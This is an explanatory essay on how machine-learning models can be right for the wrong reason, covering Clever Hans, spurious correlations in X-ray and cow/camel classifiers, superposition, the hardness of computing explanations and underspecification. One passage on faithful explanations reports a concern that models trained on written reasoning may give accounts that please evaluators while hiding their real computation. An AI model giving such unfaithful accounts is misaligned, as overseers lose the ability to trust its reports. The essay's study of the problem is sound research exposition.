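# Complex models, hard-to-read patterns, and checking that a model learned its task rather than a spurious correlation

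## What it means to be right for the wrong reason

Machine learning fits a computer model to examples, whereas in older programming people wrote the rules. Researchers usually judge a model by how often it gives the right answer, but this doesn't show how the model reached its answers. It may have learned what makes an answer correct, such as the look of an infected lung, or something that happened to accompany correct answers in its examples, such as a mark that one hospital leaves on its X-rays. When the answers depend on the mark, researchers say that the model is right for the wrong reason. Detecting such cases is one of the main uses of explainable AI, the field that studies how models reach their outputs.

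### Clever Hans

The standard example is Hans, a horse that Wilhelm von Osten, a mathematics teacher in Berlin, exhibited in the first years of the twentieth century. Hans seemed to read, count and do sums, tapping out his answers with a hoof. In 1904 a commission of thirteen led by the psychologist Carl Stumpf investigated and found no trickery. In *Clever Hans*, published in German in 1907, Stumpf's assistant Oskar Pfungst reported the experiments that settled the matter.

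Pfungst gave Hans the same kinds of problem when the questioner knew the answer and when nobody present did. Shown cards with numerals, the horse tapped the right number in 98% of 42 tests when the questioner knew it and in 8% of 49 tests when no one did. For addition, two men each whispered a number into his ear, so that neither knew the sum. Hans got 3 of 31 sums right, compared with 29 of 31 when the men knew both numbers. Pfungst then fitted him with large blinders. Hans answered correctly in 89% of the tests in which he could see the questioner and in 6% of those in which he could not.

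The cue was a movement of the head. After posing a problem, a questioner bent forward slightly to watch the hoof, and Hans began to tap. When the taps reached the expected number, the questioner's head jerked up very slightly, and Hans stopped. Pfungst found that a questioner could turn his back and still stop the tapping, so Hans was not reading faces, as retellings often claim. Pfungst also produced the cue on purpose. He asked for the sum of 3 and 4 and held still until the count reached 14, and Hans tapped 14.

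Von Osten made the movement without knowing it, so he had not cheated. Hans's record under ordinary conditions was also real. He could have kept answering new questions correctly for as long as the people asking them knew the answers.

The name reached computing through several fields. In research on music-analysis software, Sturm's *The "Horse" Inside* (2016) used "horse" for a system that appears to solve a problem but does not. *Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) applied the full name to an image classifier that recognised horses largely by a source tag, which appeared in about a fifth of the horse pictures. Pasting the tag onto a picture of a car changed the classifier's answer to "horse", much as Pfungst's delayed jerk had changed Hans's answer from seven to fourteen.

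### How a classifier comes to use a shortcut

A classifier is a model that sorts inputs into classes, for instance chest X-rays with pneumonia and chest X-rays without. Its builders collect scans and attach to each one a label, the answer they take to be correct. The model has a large number of adjustable quantities, its parameters, written together as θ, and it turns a scan x into a prediction f(x; θ). A loss function ℓ puts a number on how far the prediction lies from the label y. Training adjusts θ to make the average loss over the n training examples small:

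L(θ) = (1/n) · [ℓ(f(x₁; θ), y₁) + … + ℓ(f(xₙ; θ), yₙ)]

The formula has no term for lungs. A feature is any property of the input that a model can detect and use, such as a cloudy patch in the chest or a bright shape in the corner of the picture. Training favours whichever features lower the average.

The builders then test the model on scans from the same source that they kept out of training. The share it gets right is its held-out accuracy. *Model Science* (2025), which grades ways of evaluating a model, ranks this above testing on the training data. The ranking makes sense, because a model that had only memorised its training examples would do well on them and badly on anything new.

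Suppose the scans come in equal numbers from two hospitals. Hospital A places a small metal tag beside the patient, which leaves a white mark on the image, and 90% of its scans show pneumonia. Hospital B uses no tag, and 10% of its scans show pneumonia. A model that labels every tagged scan "pneumonia" and every untagged scan "healthy" is right 90% of the time. It is also right on about 90% of held-out scans, because those come from the same two hospitals.

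The percentages here are invented, but the tag comes from real cases. Ye, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, describe trials in which pneumonia classifiers relied on metal tokens in scans from different hospitals. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, used 158,323 radiographs from three institutions to study how well such classifiers work when moved from one hospital system to another.

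The relation between tag and diagnosis is a spurious correlation, which is a relation between a feature and the label that holds in the data but is not part of what makes the label correct. A shortcut is a spurious correlation that a model has learned to rely on. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) makes the same distinction, which matters because a model can learn from scans full of tags and still ignore them. The survey also separates spurious correlations by origin. Waterbirds appear against water more often than landbirds do, so a water background would predict "waterbird" even in perfectly gathered photographs. The hospital tag predicts pneumonia only because of how someone assembled the data.

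What counts as spurious depends on the task. A program that sorts scans by hospital should use the hospital tag and ignore the state of the lungs. Even for the same task, researchers use different tests to decide whether a correlation is spurious. *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (2024) identifies four: relevance to the task, generalisation to new data, likeness to human judgement, and harm.

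The lungs also predict the diagnosis, but a model often doesn't learn to rely on them. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* gives two reasons that apply to the X-ray case: training tends to pick up whichever correlation is easier to learn, and it tends to favor the spurious feature when the relevant one is noisier. A metal tag looks much the same on every scan, while pneumonia varies from patient to patient and can be faint.

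A model that relies on the tag can fail when the data change. Suppose a third hospital uses the tag for all its patients, 10% of whom have pneumonia. The model now labels every scan as pneumonia and is right on one in ten. Such a change between a model's training data and the data it is later used on is called a distribution shift. Until one occurs, a model that uses the tag may score as well as one that uses the appearance of the lungs.

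### Model semantics and task semantics

The task semantics are the properties of the input that make an answer correct, given what the task means. For pneumonia, these are visible signs of infection. The model semantics are the properties that the model's features track and its outputs depend on. In the invented case, the model semantics consist only of the tag and share nothing with the task semantics. Real models are usually less clear-cut and may depend on both the tag and the lungs, in proportions nobody chose.

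Models can also depend on something nobody has identified. *All I Hear is Noise* (2026) cites work by Haynes and colleagues on COVID-19 classifiers, in which covering the lung regions of the X-rays did not affect the performance of some models. This suggests that those models relied little on signs of disease in the lungs, though it does not show what they relied on instead.

Cases like these are why an explanation of a model should show that the model semantics agree with the task semantics.

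The literature has several names for related but slightly different ideas. In *Right for the Right Reasons*, Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017) wanted models whose predictions rest on the proper grounds. They measured how strongly the output responds to small changes in each part of the input, and during training they penalised that response in parts chosen with the help of expert annotation. In *Probing Model Signal-Awareness via Prediction-Preserving Input Minimization*, Suneja, Zheng and colleagues (2020) use "signal awareness" to describe whether a model that looks for security flaws in program code picks up the flaw itself. A model lacks signal awareness if it separates flawed from healthy code by, say, sample length or variable names.

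Semantic match is the agreement between what an explanation tracks and the human concept that a reader takes it to show. *Fixing confirmation bias in feature attribution methods via semantic match* (Cinà, Fernández-Llaneza and colleagues, 2023) describes a clinician who uses a model to diagnose metabolic disorders from images. The explanations highlight build-ups of fat in the liver. The clinician recognises fatty liver, a metabolic condition, in the highlighted region and may assume that the model has learned to recognise it too. But the highlighting marks only a place in the image, and the model may be responding to something else in the same spot. Without semantic match, an explanation can make it seem that the model has learned its task when it has learned something else.

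### Four families of explanation

Most methods intended to meet the demand are post hoc, meaning they use a separate procedure after training to explain the model's behaviour. Four types of post hoc method are common.

Feature attribution gives each part of the input a score for its contribution to the output. A model with two inputs is enough to show the idea. Let c be the cloudiness of the lungs on a scale from 0 to 1, and let t be 1 if the scan has a tag and 0 if it has none. Suppose that training has produced the rule

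score = 2c + 3t

and that the model reports pneumonia when the score exceeds 2.5. For a tagged scan with cloudiness 0.9 the score is 1.8 + 3 = 4.8. The natural attribution is 1.8 to the lungs and 3 to the tag, and the two add up to the output, a property that the method of Lapuschkin and colleagues also has. A tagged scan with nearly clear lungs, at 0.1, scores 3.2, and the model reports pneumonia. An untagged scan can never score above 2, however cloudy the lungs.

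Even in this small case, two correct calculations can give different attributions because they compare the scan with different things. The untagged scan with cloudiness 0.9 scores 1.8, so the model misses the disease. Multiplying weights by inputs, which compares each input with zero, gives the lungs 1.8 and the tag 0, as though the tag had played no part. SHAP, a popular attribution method, in its common form compares each input with its average. If average cloudiness is 0.5 and half the scans have tags, the lungs receive 2 × (0.9 − 0.5) = 0.8 and the tag receives 3 × (0 − 0.5) = −1.5, so the missing tag now appears to have pulled the score down.

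An attribution also covers one input at a time, but people want a general conclusion. As *ExSum* (2022) points out, someone who says that a model relies on a watermark means that it is likely to do so on any image that has one. Supporting that claim takes more evidence than a few attribution scores.

Concept tests start from a human idea instead of from parts of the input. The investigator collects examples of the concept, such as scans with a tag, and control examples, then finds the direction in the model's internal activations that separates the two sets. The investigator then measures whether moving along that direction raises or lowers the output. One concept can span many features. However, someone has to define the concept by example, which *Concept-based model explanations for Electronic Health Records* (2020) found harder with real patient records than with toy data. Investigators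 also can't easily test for a tag that nobody has noticed.

Some methods rank training examples by how much each one influenced the model's output for a given scan. One way to estimate an example's influence is to estimate how much the output would change if the model had been trained without it. If the top-ranked examples for a pneumonia patient are scans that share the tag but show quite different lungs, the model may be relying on the tag.

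Analysis of internal representations examines the activation vectors that encode an input as the model computes its answer. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) distinguishes how a model produces a behaviour, which this analysis addresses, from why it does so, which the paper explains by causes in the training data. A recent example of such analysis is *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025), which compares a model's internal components with lists of valid and spurious concepts. For the class "Ox", the spurious concepts included palm trees and watermarks.

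### Faithful and plausible explanations

An explanation is faithful if it describes what the model computes, and plausible if it looks sensible to a person. It can have either property without the other. Von Osten's account of his horse, for example, was plausible but not faithful.

Von Osten believed that Hans heard the questions, including those that a questioner only spoke inwardly. The idea had some basis, since horses have keen hearing and earlier experiments had shown that a good ear can pick up the faintest whisper. Von Osten tested it. In 20 trials he blocked the supposed sound, with ear-muffs or by closing his nose and mouth, and 95% of the answers were wrong. In 28 trials he left a path for the sound, and every answer was right. Pfungst repeated both kinds of trial and got correct answers with the sound blocked. He got equally good answers when he did not ask the question at all,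 even inwardly, because the horse was watching his head. Pfungst put von Osten's results down to autosuggestion, meaning that the questioner expected failure in one set of trials and success in the other, and his head moved accordingly.

The reasons a model writes out can also differ from the computation behind its answer. *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026) warns that training on written chains of reasoning may make models better at producing explanations that satisfy a human evaluator without making their computation any less hidden. The essay presents this as a concern about what training rewards rather than a measured result. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) raises the same doubt about any human, animal or machine that reports on its own internal states.

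## Why complex architectures and training make learned patterns hard to read

If an account of a model is unreliable, anyone with a copy of the model can still list its parameters, but the list doesn't show which properties of the input the model uses. This is because people specify how a model learns and leave what it learns to training, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) points out.

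### What reading a model requires

In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) distinguished three senses in which a model can be transparent. A model is simulatable if a person can take an input and the parameters and work through every calculation in a reasonable time. It is decomposable if each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation. It is algorithmically transparent if people understand its training procedure well enough to prove, for example, that the procedure always settles on the same solution.

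The invented X-ray rule, score = 2c + 3t, has all of these. Anyone can compute it by hand from the cloudiness of the lungs, c, and the presence of a tag, t. The weight 3 is the amount a tag adds to the score. If training minimises squared error, and cloudiness and tags aren't perfectly correlated, there is one best pair of weights, and every training run should reach it.

Even a linear model can be hard to read. A model with 10,000 inputs is too large for anyone to hold in mind. If engineers built the inputs from complicated combinations of the raw data, nobody can say what a weight refers to. Weights on familiar inputs can also mislead. In Lipton's example, the weight on vaccination in a model of flu risk may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also has inputs for old age, infancy and weak immunity.

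Decision trees, which reach an answer through a series of yes/no questions, have a similar problem. A full tree that asks 20 questions on every path has 2²⁰ endpoints, or about a million. A person can follow one patient's path in a minute and still have little idea how the tree handles other patients. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, a 2026 comparison of inherently interpretable models, limits the depth of its trees for this reason. Lipton concluded that neither linear models nor trees are interpretable by nature, and that a compact neural network could be more transparent than an unwieldy tree.

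The review *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019) treats the senses of transparency as nested, so that any model a person can simulate is also decomposable and algorithmically transparent. Lipton treats them separately, which seems safer. A person can compute the output of a network with four hidden units by hand, but those units may have no meaning that anyone can name, and a second training run may produce different units.

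### Interactions and layers

Some nonlinear models can still be read one part at a time. An additive model computes a separate curve for each input and sums the results, so a reader can plot the curve for age without considering blood pressure. *Shedding Light on Black Box Machine Learning Algorithms* (2018) attributes this to the absence of interactions, which are cases where the effect of one input depends on the value of another.

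Neural networks produce interactions through hidden units, often called neurons. Each unit adds up weighted inputs and passes the sum through a nonlinear function. A common choice is ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into 0. One such unit is enough to change the X-ray rule:

score = 3t + 2 · ReLU(c − t)

For an untagged scan, t is 0 and the score is 2c. For a tagged scan, c − 1 is never above 0, so the hidden unit outputs 0 and the score is always 3. Cloudiness therefore affects the score only in untagged scans, which means the 2 in the model's file no longer describes the effect of cloudiness in every scan.

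With the same threshold of 2.5, this network gives the same diagnosis as 2c + 3t on every scan. Both report pneumonia whenever there is a tag. Their accuracy is therefore identical on any test set, even though only 2c + 3t takes the lungs of tagged patients into account in its score.

Stacking layers causes further trouble, because units in a later layer receive the outputs of earlier units instead of the inputs themselves. Suppose that one network has hidden units c and t, with output weights 2 and 3. Another has hidden units c + t and c, with output weights 3 and −1. The second network computes

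3(c + t) − c = 2c + 3t

so the two agree exactly. But in the second network the unit that carries cloudiness alone has a weight of −1. A reader who looked only at that weight would conclude that cloudy lungs count against pneumonia. The right answer comes from following both routes, +3 through one unit and −1 through the other. In a network with ten fully connected hidden layers of 100 units each, 10²⁰ routes lead from a single input to the output, and the ReLUs switch different ones off for different scans.

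Deep networks lack decomposability, and they are usually too large to be simulatable. But Lipton pointed out that they tend to work on raw pixels or words, which people understand, while a linear model of similar accuracy may need heavily engineered inputs.

A model that is hard to read is also harder to repair. In 2015 Google's photo service labelled pictures of Black people as gorillas. In *On the Semantic Interpretability of Artificial Intelligence Models*, Silva, Freitas and Handschuh (2019) attribute the error to wrong correlations between image features and suggest that the model's complexity may have prevented a quick fix. Google removed the labels "gorilla", "chimp", "chimpanzee" and "monkey", which stopped the offensive output but didn't correct the learned pattern behind it. The workaround was still in place almost three years later.

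### Superposition

Hidden units could be readable even if weights are not. If one unit responded only to metal tags and another only to cloudy lungs, an investigator could check, unit by unit, what the model had learned. Some units do behave like this. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) mention units in an image classifier that detect curves, but they say that units in large language models rarely correspond to clean features. Many are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things.

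In their proposed explanation, each feature is a direction. A layer with m units produces m numbers, which locate a point in m-dimensional space, and when a feature is present, the point moves along that feature's direction. If all the directions are at right angles, the features don't interfere with one another, but the layer can hold only m of them. Superposition means storing more than m features by using directions that are not all at right angles.

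Take three features that a layer might need for chest X-rays, a metal tag, a pacemaker and a broken rib, and suppose that the layer has only two units. The best even spacing puts the directions 120 degrees apart:

tag = (1, 0)

pacemaker = (−1/2, √3/2)

broken rib = (−1/2, −√3/2)

Each direction has length 1 and the cosine of 120 degrees is −1/2, so the dot product of any two directions is −1/2. For a scan with only a tag, the layer holds the point (1, 0). A later layer can read each feature by taking the dot product of this point with the feature's direction, which gives 1 for the tag and −1/2 for each of the other two features. The −1/2 values are interference, and a ReLU turns them into 0, which makes the reading exactly right.

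If the patient has both a tag and a pacemaker, the two directions add up to (1/2, √3/2). The readings are 1/2 for the tag, 1/2 for the pacemaker and −1 for the rib, so after the ReLU the tag and the pacemaker each appear at half strength. If all three features are present, the directions cancel and the layer holds (0, 0), as it would for a scan with none of them.

The example also shows why a single unit can look confusing. The first unit has the value 1 for a tag and −1/2 for a pacemaker or a broken rib, so someone studying it alone would see it respond to all three, with no obvious theme.

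Whether the arrangement is worthwhile depends on how often features occur together. If each of the three features appears independently in 1% of scans, about 2.9% of scans contain exactly one, and 0.03% contain two or more. If each appears independently in half of scans, half of scans contain two or more, so interference often does damage.

Elhage and colleagues tested this by training small networks to compress artificial features into fewer dimensions and then recover them. A network with two dimensions and five features of differing importance stored only the two most important features when all five were usually present. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the network stored four features in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon.

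Networks without a ReLU at the output did not do this. For that case the loss is roughly the sum of a penalty for features left out and a penalty for overlap, which for directions wᵢ and importances Iᵢ is

Σᵢ Iᵢ(1 − |wᵢ|²)² + Σᵢ≠ⱼ Iⱼ(wⱼ · wᵢ)²

With three equally important features at 120 degrees, the first sum is 0 and the second has six terms of 1/4 each, for a total of 1.5. Dropping one feature and storing the other two at right angles gives a total of only 1. With a ReLU, the overlap causes no error as long as only one feature is present at a time, because the interference is negative and the ReLU removes it.

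Their findings on features that occur together are the most relevant to shortcuts. The networks tended to store such features at right angles when there was room and side by side when there was not. They sometimes merged a pair into a single direction when space ran short. Tags and cloudy lungs occur together in the X-ray example, so a network might store one direction for the combination. An investigator looking for separate tag and lung features would then find neither, and nothing inside that layer would clearly show which one the model relies on. This example extrapolates from small networks and synthetic data, and Elhage and colleagues write that it is "very unclear what to generalize to real networks".

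Giving a network more capacity may not solve the problem either. *Spectral Superposition* (2026) cites an argument by Lecomte and colleagues that units can come to mix features incidentally, even when the network has enough capacity to give each feature its own unit. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that superposition suits rare features, while frequent or safety-critical ones may require cleaner directions. By that reasoning, a rare shortcut, such as a hospital tag that appears in one scan in a thousand, would suit superposition, which would make it harder to read.

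### What training leaves behind

Modern models usually go through several stages of training. A language model starts with pretraining, in which it learns to predict the next word across an enormous body of text and can learn a feature for any regularity that helps with prediction. Developers then fine-tune the model by continuing its training on a smaller set of examples of the task they want. Many also use reinforcement learning, in which the model's outputs receive rewards and training makes highly rewarded outputs more likely.

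Each stage starts from the parameters that the previous one produced, and it may not remove what it doesn't need. Suppose that developers fine-tune the rule 2c + 3t on scans from Hospital B, where nobody has a tag. Training usually works by gradient descent, which changes each weight in proportion to the effect that a small change in it would have on the loss. For the tag's weight w, that effect is

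∂ℓ/∂w = (∂ℓ/∂score) · t

and t is 0 in every scan. The weight on cloudiness can grow until the model is good at diagnosing Hospital B's patients, while the weight on the tag stays at 3. Held-out scans from Hospital B contain no tags either, so they don't reveal it. The shortcut returns with the first tagged scan. Many training procedures gradually shrink all weights, which would make the real case less stark, but the example shows how a model can keep a feature that its latest training data never used.

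Reinforcement learning can add features in another way, because the reward is a single number for a whole output. Suppose a model writes reports on X-rays and raters prefer longer reports. Training strengthens whatever made the rewarded reports more likely. That may include both better recognition of pneumonia and a habit of writing at length, and the reward doesn't separate the two.

Developers also begin training from random parameter values, and different values can lead to different internal solutions. Some differences are trivial. Swapping two hidden units along with their weights doesn't change the network's output, so a layer of 100 units has 100!, or about 10¹⁵⁸, equivalent arrangements. Other differences affect what a reader would conclude, as with the two networks that compute 2c + 3t through different hidden units. Both have the same loss, so it can't be used to choose between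 them. *On Interpretability of Artificial Neural Networks* (2020) describes this lack of a unique solution as a limit on the transparency of deep models.

Elhage and colleagues found that even networks with only two hidden dimensions often got stuck in an inferior arrangement of features during training, so they had to fit each network several times and keep the one with the lowest loss. A researcher's labels for the units of one trained model may therefore be wrong for another, even one with the same design and training data.

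In a general-purpose model, an explanation that holds for one task may not hold for another, even within the same copy of the model. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) discusses this in terms of circuits, the parts of a network that together carry out a behaviour. One weight can belong to many circuits and contribute something different to each.

The three directions at 120 degrees show how this could mislead someone. In a collection of scans with tags but no pacemakers or broken ribs, the first unit tracks tags perfectly, so "tag detector" is a fair description. In scans of heart patients, the same unit goes to −1/2 whenever a pacemaker appears. Elhage and colleagues produced a larger case, with two sets of ten features stored in ten dimensions. Features in the same set always appeared together, and the network stored them at nearly right angles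 to one another. A researcher who tested the network on one set alone would have seen almost no sign of superposition.

### How hard explanations are to compute

People who can't read a whole model might still ask precise questions about single predictions, such as whether the tag alone was enough to produce a diagnosis. In *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020) compared how hard such questions are to answer for linear classifiers, decision trees (with a slightly broader class of diagrams) and multilayer networks, all with yes/no inputs and outputs.

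| Question about a prediction | Decision trees | Linear classifiers | Multilayer networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would changing at most k inputs change the output? | easy | easy | NP-complete |
| Do these particular inputs fix the output, whatever the rest are? | easy | easy | coNP-complete |
| Is there any set of at most k inputs that fixes the output? | NP-complete | easy | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| With some inputs fixed, how many ways of filling in the rest give a "yes"? | easy | #P-complete | #P-complete |

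"Easy" means the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. Nobody knows a method that fast for NP-complete or coNP-complete problems, and most computer scientists believe none exists. In the worst case, the known methods need time that grows exponentially. Thirty free inputs have about a billion combinations of values, and 300 have about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Σ₂ᵖ-complete problems are thought to be harder still, here because a search has to consider many sets of inputs and checking even one set is a hard problem. #P-complete problems require counting all the solutions.

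For a linear classifier, we can check whether the tag is sufficient with one calculation, by setting every other input to the value least favourable to the diagnosis. In the rule 2c + 3t, the least favourable cloudiness is 0, so the score with the tag present is 3 and the model still reports pneumonia. This works because each input always pushes the score in the same direction. In a network, the least favourable value of one input can depend on all the others.

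The proofs use the fact that ReLU networks can compute any logical formula. For inputs of 0 or 1, ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) is 1 only if both inputs are 1 (AND), and ReLU(1 − x) swaps 0 and 1 (NOT), and any formula can be built from these two operations. A fast method for explaining every network would therefore also solve logical problems that computer scientists regard as intractable.

In the table, linear classifiers are easier for finding the smallest sufficient set of inputs and trees are easier for counting, so neither is easier overall. Barceló and colleagues also showed that, for the question about changing at most k inputs, a restricted class of networks with 6 layers is easier to explain than the same class with 36, if a standard but unproven assumption in complexity theory holds.

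Bassan, Amir and colleagues (2025) later showed in *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* that combining simple models can make them hard to explain. They studied ensembles, in which several models vote on the answer. Explaining an ensemble of just two linear models was intractable across the types of explanation they considered, though ensembles of a few decision trees were manageable for several types. Making each model tiny did not help if the number of models could grow.

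Interactions have a similar effect. Refaeli, Elboher and colleagues (2026), in *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?*, start from neural additive models, which use a separate small network for each input and add up the results. In such a model, the number of verification steps needed to find the smallest set of inputs that guarantees a prediction grows only in proportion to the number of inputs, though each step can itself be hard. Once the model contains interactions among groups of inputs, the problem is as hard as for general networks, even if the size of the groups is limited.

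They suggest making explanations easier to compute by either using models whose interactions rarely overlap or accepting a stricter guarantee. Suppose two components share an input. When it is 0 they contribute −2 and 3, and when it is 1 they contribute 3 and −2. The total is always 1, so the shared input can't change a positive prediction. The stricter test finds the worst case for each component separately, even if that requires the input to have two different values at once. This gives a total of −2 − 2 = −4, so the explanation must include the input. The resulting explanation is still correct, but it may list more inputs than necessary.

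Popular explanation methods face the same limits. *On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values* (2025) proves that computing SHAP scores exactly is intractable for a wide range of neural networks and tree ensembles. Artelt, Olsen and Tierney (2026), in *On the Hardness of Computing Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations in XAI*, find that explanations based on minimal changes to the input are often hard to compute and, under certain assumptions, hard even to approximate. *Hard to Explain* (2024) considers explanations restricted to realistic inputs, as judged by a second model. If that model is a neural network, its complexity dominates the difficulty of computing an explanation, even when the classifier is simple.

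These results concern worst cases, and Barceló and colleagues don't claim to have defined interpretability for people. A linear classifier with a million inputs, for example, is easy to query but far too large for a person to read. Testing a suspected shortcut is also much easier than searching for an unknown one. An investigator who already suspects the tag can erase it from a scan and run the model again, which takes little compute for any network. It is harder to find the smallest set of inputs that matters when nobody suspects a particular shortcut, or to guarantee that no other inputs matter.

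### Whether more complexity always means less interpretability

If simple models are easier to question, it matters how much accuracy they give up. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019) that simple models are often about as accurate as complex ones on tabular data, provided the columns are meaningful, such as age or blood pressure, and people have prepared the data properly.

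One of her examples is predicting re-arrest. COMPAS, a proprietary program that US courts have used, may draw on more than 130 factors. A program called CORELS learned a short list of rules from data on defendants in Florida. The list predicts re-arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. Rudin reports that the list is about as accurate as COMPAS. The rules may still rely on something they shouldn't, but anyone can see that they use age and sex, and object to it.

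Rudin's argument is weaker where the inputs are pixels or words, because no single pixel means anything. Simple models can also be less accurate on other data. Refaeli and colleagues tested nine benchmarks and found that models with interactions were significantly more accurate than standard neural additive models. A developer can train both a simple and a complex model to find out whether the simple one is less accurate on a given problem, and Rudin's examples are a good reason to do this before assuming that it is.

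The evidence on whether larger networks are harder to read depends on how readability is measured. In *Network Dissection* (2017), Bau, Zhou and colleagues looked for hidden units in image classifiers whose responses overlapped with labelled objects, parts or textures. Deeper networks had more distinct detectors of this kind, with ResNet ahead of VGG, GoogLeNet and AlexNet. In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023), Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel instead tested how well people understood units. They showed participants images that activated a unit strongly or weakly and asked which of two new images would activate it more.

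The researchers collected more than 130,000 responses on 767 units from nine models. Neither larger models nor larger training sets made units easier to understand, and none of the newer models did better than GoogLeNet, from 2014. The two studies can both be right, because a unit's activity may overlap with dogs well enough for it to count as a dog detector while the unit still responds to so much else that people can't predict its behaviour. Prediction seems the more useful test for checking reliance on a shortcut, since the aim is to know what the unit will do on images nobody has examined.

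Researchers can also train large models to be more readable. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) does this with transformers, the networks behind current language models. Training forces most of the weights to zero, so each unit receives input from only a few others. The researchers then pruned the models to the smallest circuits that could still perform a set of simple tasks. These were about 16 times smaller than the circuits in dense models with comparable pretraining loss. Deleting only a circuit severely impaired performance, which is good evidence that the model depended on it.

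*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* reports that a large fraction of the weights in sparse models can be explained individually, if one counts the zeros, which need no explanation. The same was not true of dense models. Sparsity partly restores the decomposability that ordinary networks lose, but it has drawbacks. The paper describes the sparse models as retaining "some language modeling capability", a modest standard next to current dense models. The 16-fold comparison also matches models by pretraining loss, which leaves out any extra size or computation the sparse model needed to reach that loss.

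*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* describes a possible way to study a dense model without replacing it. Researchers train a sparse model alongside an existing dense one, together with linear maps, called bridges, that convert each model's internal representations into the other's. People could then read the sparse model to learn about the dense one. Their findings would be only as reliable as the conversion, and a shortcut that the bridges failed to carry across would remain hidden in the dense model that people use.

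## The argument that good test scores are not enough

When a model is too hard to read, its developers can still measure how often it is right. The argument that this isn't enough has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Several different learned patterns can fit the same training data equally well.
2. Those patterns can also earn the same score on held-out data from the same source.
3. Under some distribution shifts they give different answers, and some of them fail.
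4. So where such a shift is possible, something other than the held-out score has to show which pattern the model learned.

This conclusion doesn't specify what is needed besides good test scores. It could be an explanation of the model, but a different kind of test might also work, and some critics of explainable AI would prefer that.

### Cows and camels

The standard example is a classifier that tells cows from camels. *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* traces it to work by Beery and colleagues in 2018. People tend to photograph cows on pasture and camels in the desert, so a model can learn to classify the photos by the ground instead of the animal.

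Suppose half the photos show cows and half show camels, with 95% of the cows on grass, 95% of the camels on sand, and the rest the other way round. A background classifier answers "cow" for grass and "camel" for sand, so it is right on 95% of the photos. A shape classifier is also right 95% of the time on either ground. A third classifier uses both cues and picks an answer at random when they conflict. Both cues are right on 0.95 × 0.95 = 90.25% of the photos and they conflict on 9.5%, so it also scores 90.25 + 4.75 = 95%.

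| Classifier | Original photos | Balanced backgrounds | Reversed backgrounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Background only | 95% | 50% | 5% |
| Shape only | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| Both, with a coin toss | 95% | 72.5% | 50% |

In the balanced collection, half of each kind of animal stands on grass, so the ground does not help identify the animal. In the reversed collection, only 5% of the cows stand on grass and 5% of the camels on sand.

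A bigger held-out set wouldn't help tell the three classifiers apart, because each has an expected score of 95% on the original kind of photo. A tester could instead separately score the photos that show a cow on sand or a camel on grass, which make up one in twenty of the originals. The background classifier gets all of these wrong, while the shape classifier still gets 95% of them right. The second premise is therefore true of the overall score, but not of every check a tester could run on held-out data. This check does require the tester to have thought of recording the ground in each photo, and if every cow stood on grass and every camel on sand, there would be no such photos to score.

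### Underspecification

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour et al., 2020) is the best-known statement of the argument. A pipeline is the whole procedure that produces a model, including the data, architecture and training method. D'Amour and colleagues call a pipeline underspecified when it can return many models with equally strong held-out performance in the training domain. Developers often treat such models as interchangeable because their scores match.

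D'Amour and colleagues give examples from computer vision, medical imaging, language processing, medical genomics and clinical risk prediction from health records. Google Research's summary of the work, *How Underspecification Presents Challenges for Machine Learning*, adds that even training runs of the same pipeline can produce models that behave differently in deployment. This can happen after developers have dealt with the familiar causes of failure, such as badly curated data.

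D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from structural failure, in which the wrong model scores higher. This would happen if the best possible shape classifier were right only 90% of the time on the original photos. The background classifier would then score higher, and a developer who chose by score would choose the wrong model every time. In underspecification, both classifiers score 95%, and which one the developer gets depends on details such as the random starting values of the parameters.

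Ross and colleagues built a small dataset that satisfies the first premise. Each image was a 5 × 5 grid of coloured pixels. In one class, the four corners all had the same colour and the three middle pixels of the top row all had different colours. In the other class, neither was true. A network could therefore classify every image correctly by looking only at the corners or only at the top row. Networks trained from different random starts all learned the corner rule. When the researchers penalised sensitivity to the corners, the networks learned the top-row rule instead.

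The same method can search for unknown alternative patterns. A developer trains one model, finds the inputs it is most sensitive to, and trains a second model with a penalty on using them. If the second model is about as accurate as the first, the data support at least two patterns. In the coloured grids, a third round produced noisy explanations and low accuracy, which was the correct result because the grids contained only two rules.

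For the third premise, Ross and colleagues added a grey square to a corner of each image in a set of handwritten digits. The square's shade depended on the digit in the training images but was random in the test images. Without the squares, their network classified 98% of training images and 96% of test images correctly. With them, training accuracy rose to 99.6% and test accuracy fell to 55%. A developer who looked only at training accuracy would have thought the squares improved the network.

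A better learning algorithm can't solve this from the training data alone. Puli, Joshi and colleagues (2022) prove in *Nuisances via Negativa* that for any learning algorithm, there is a family of settings where one predictor is right 90% of the time in every setting, but the algorithm, after training on data from one setting, can do no better than 50% in some other setting.

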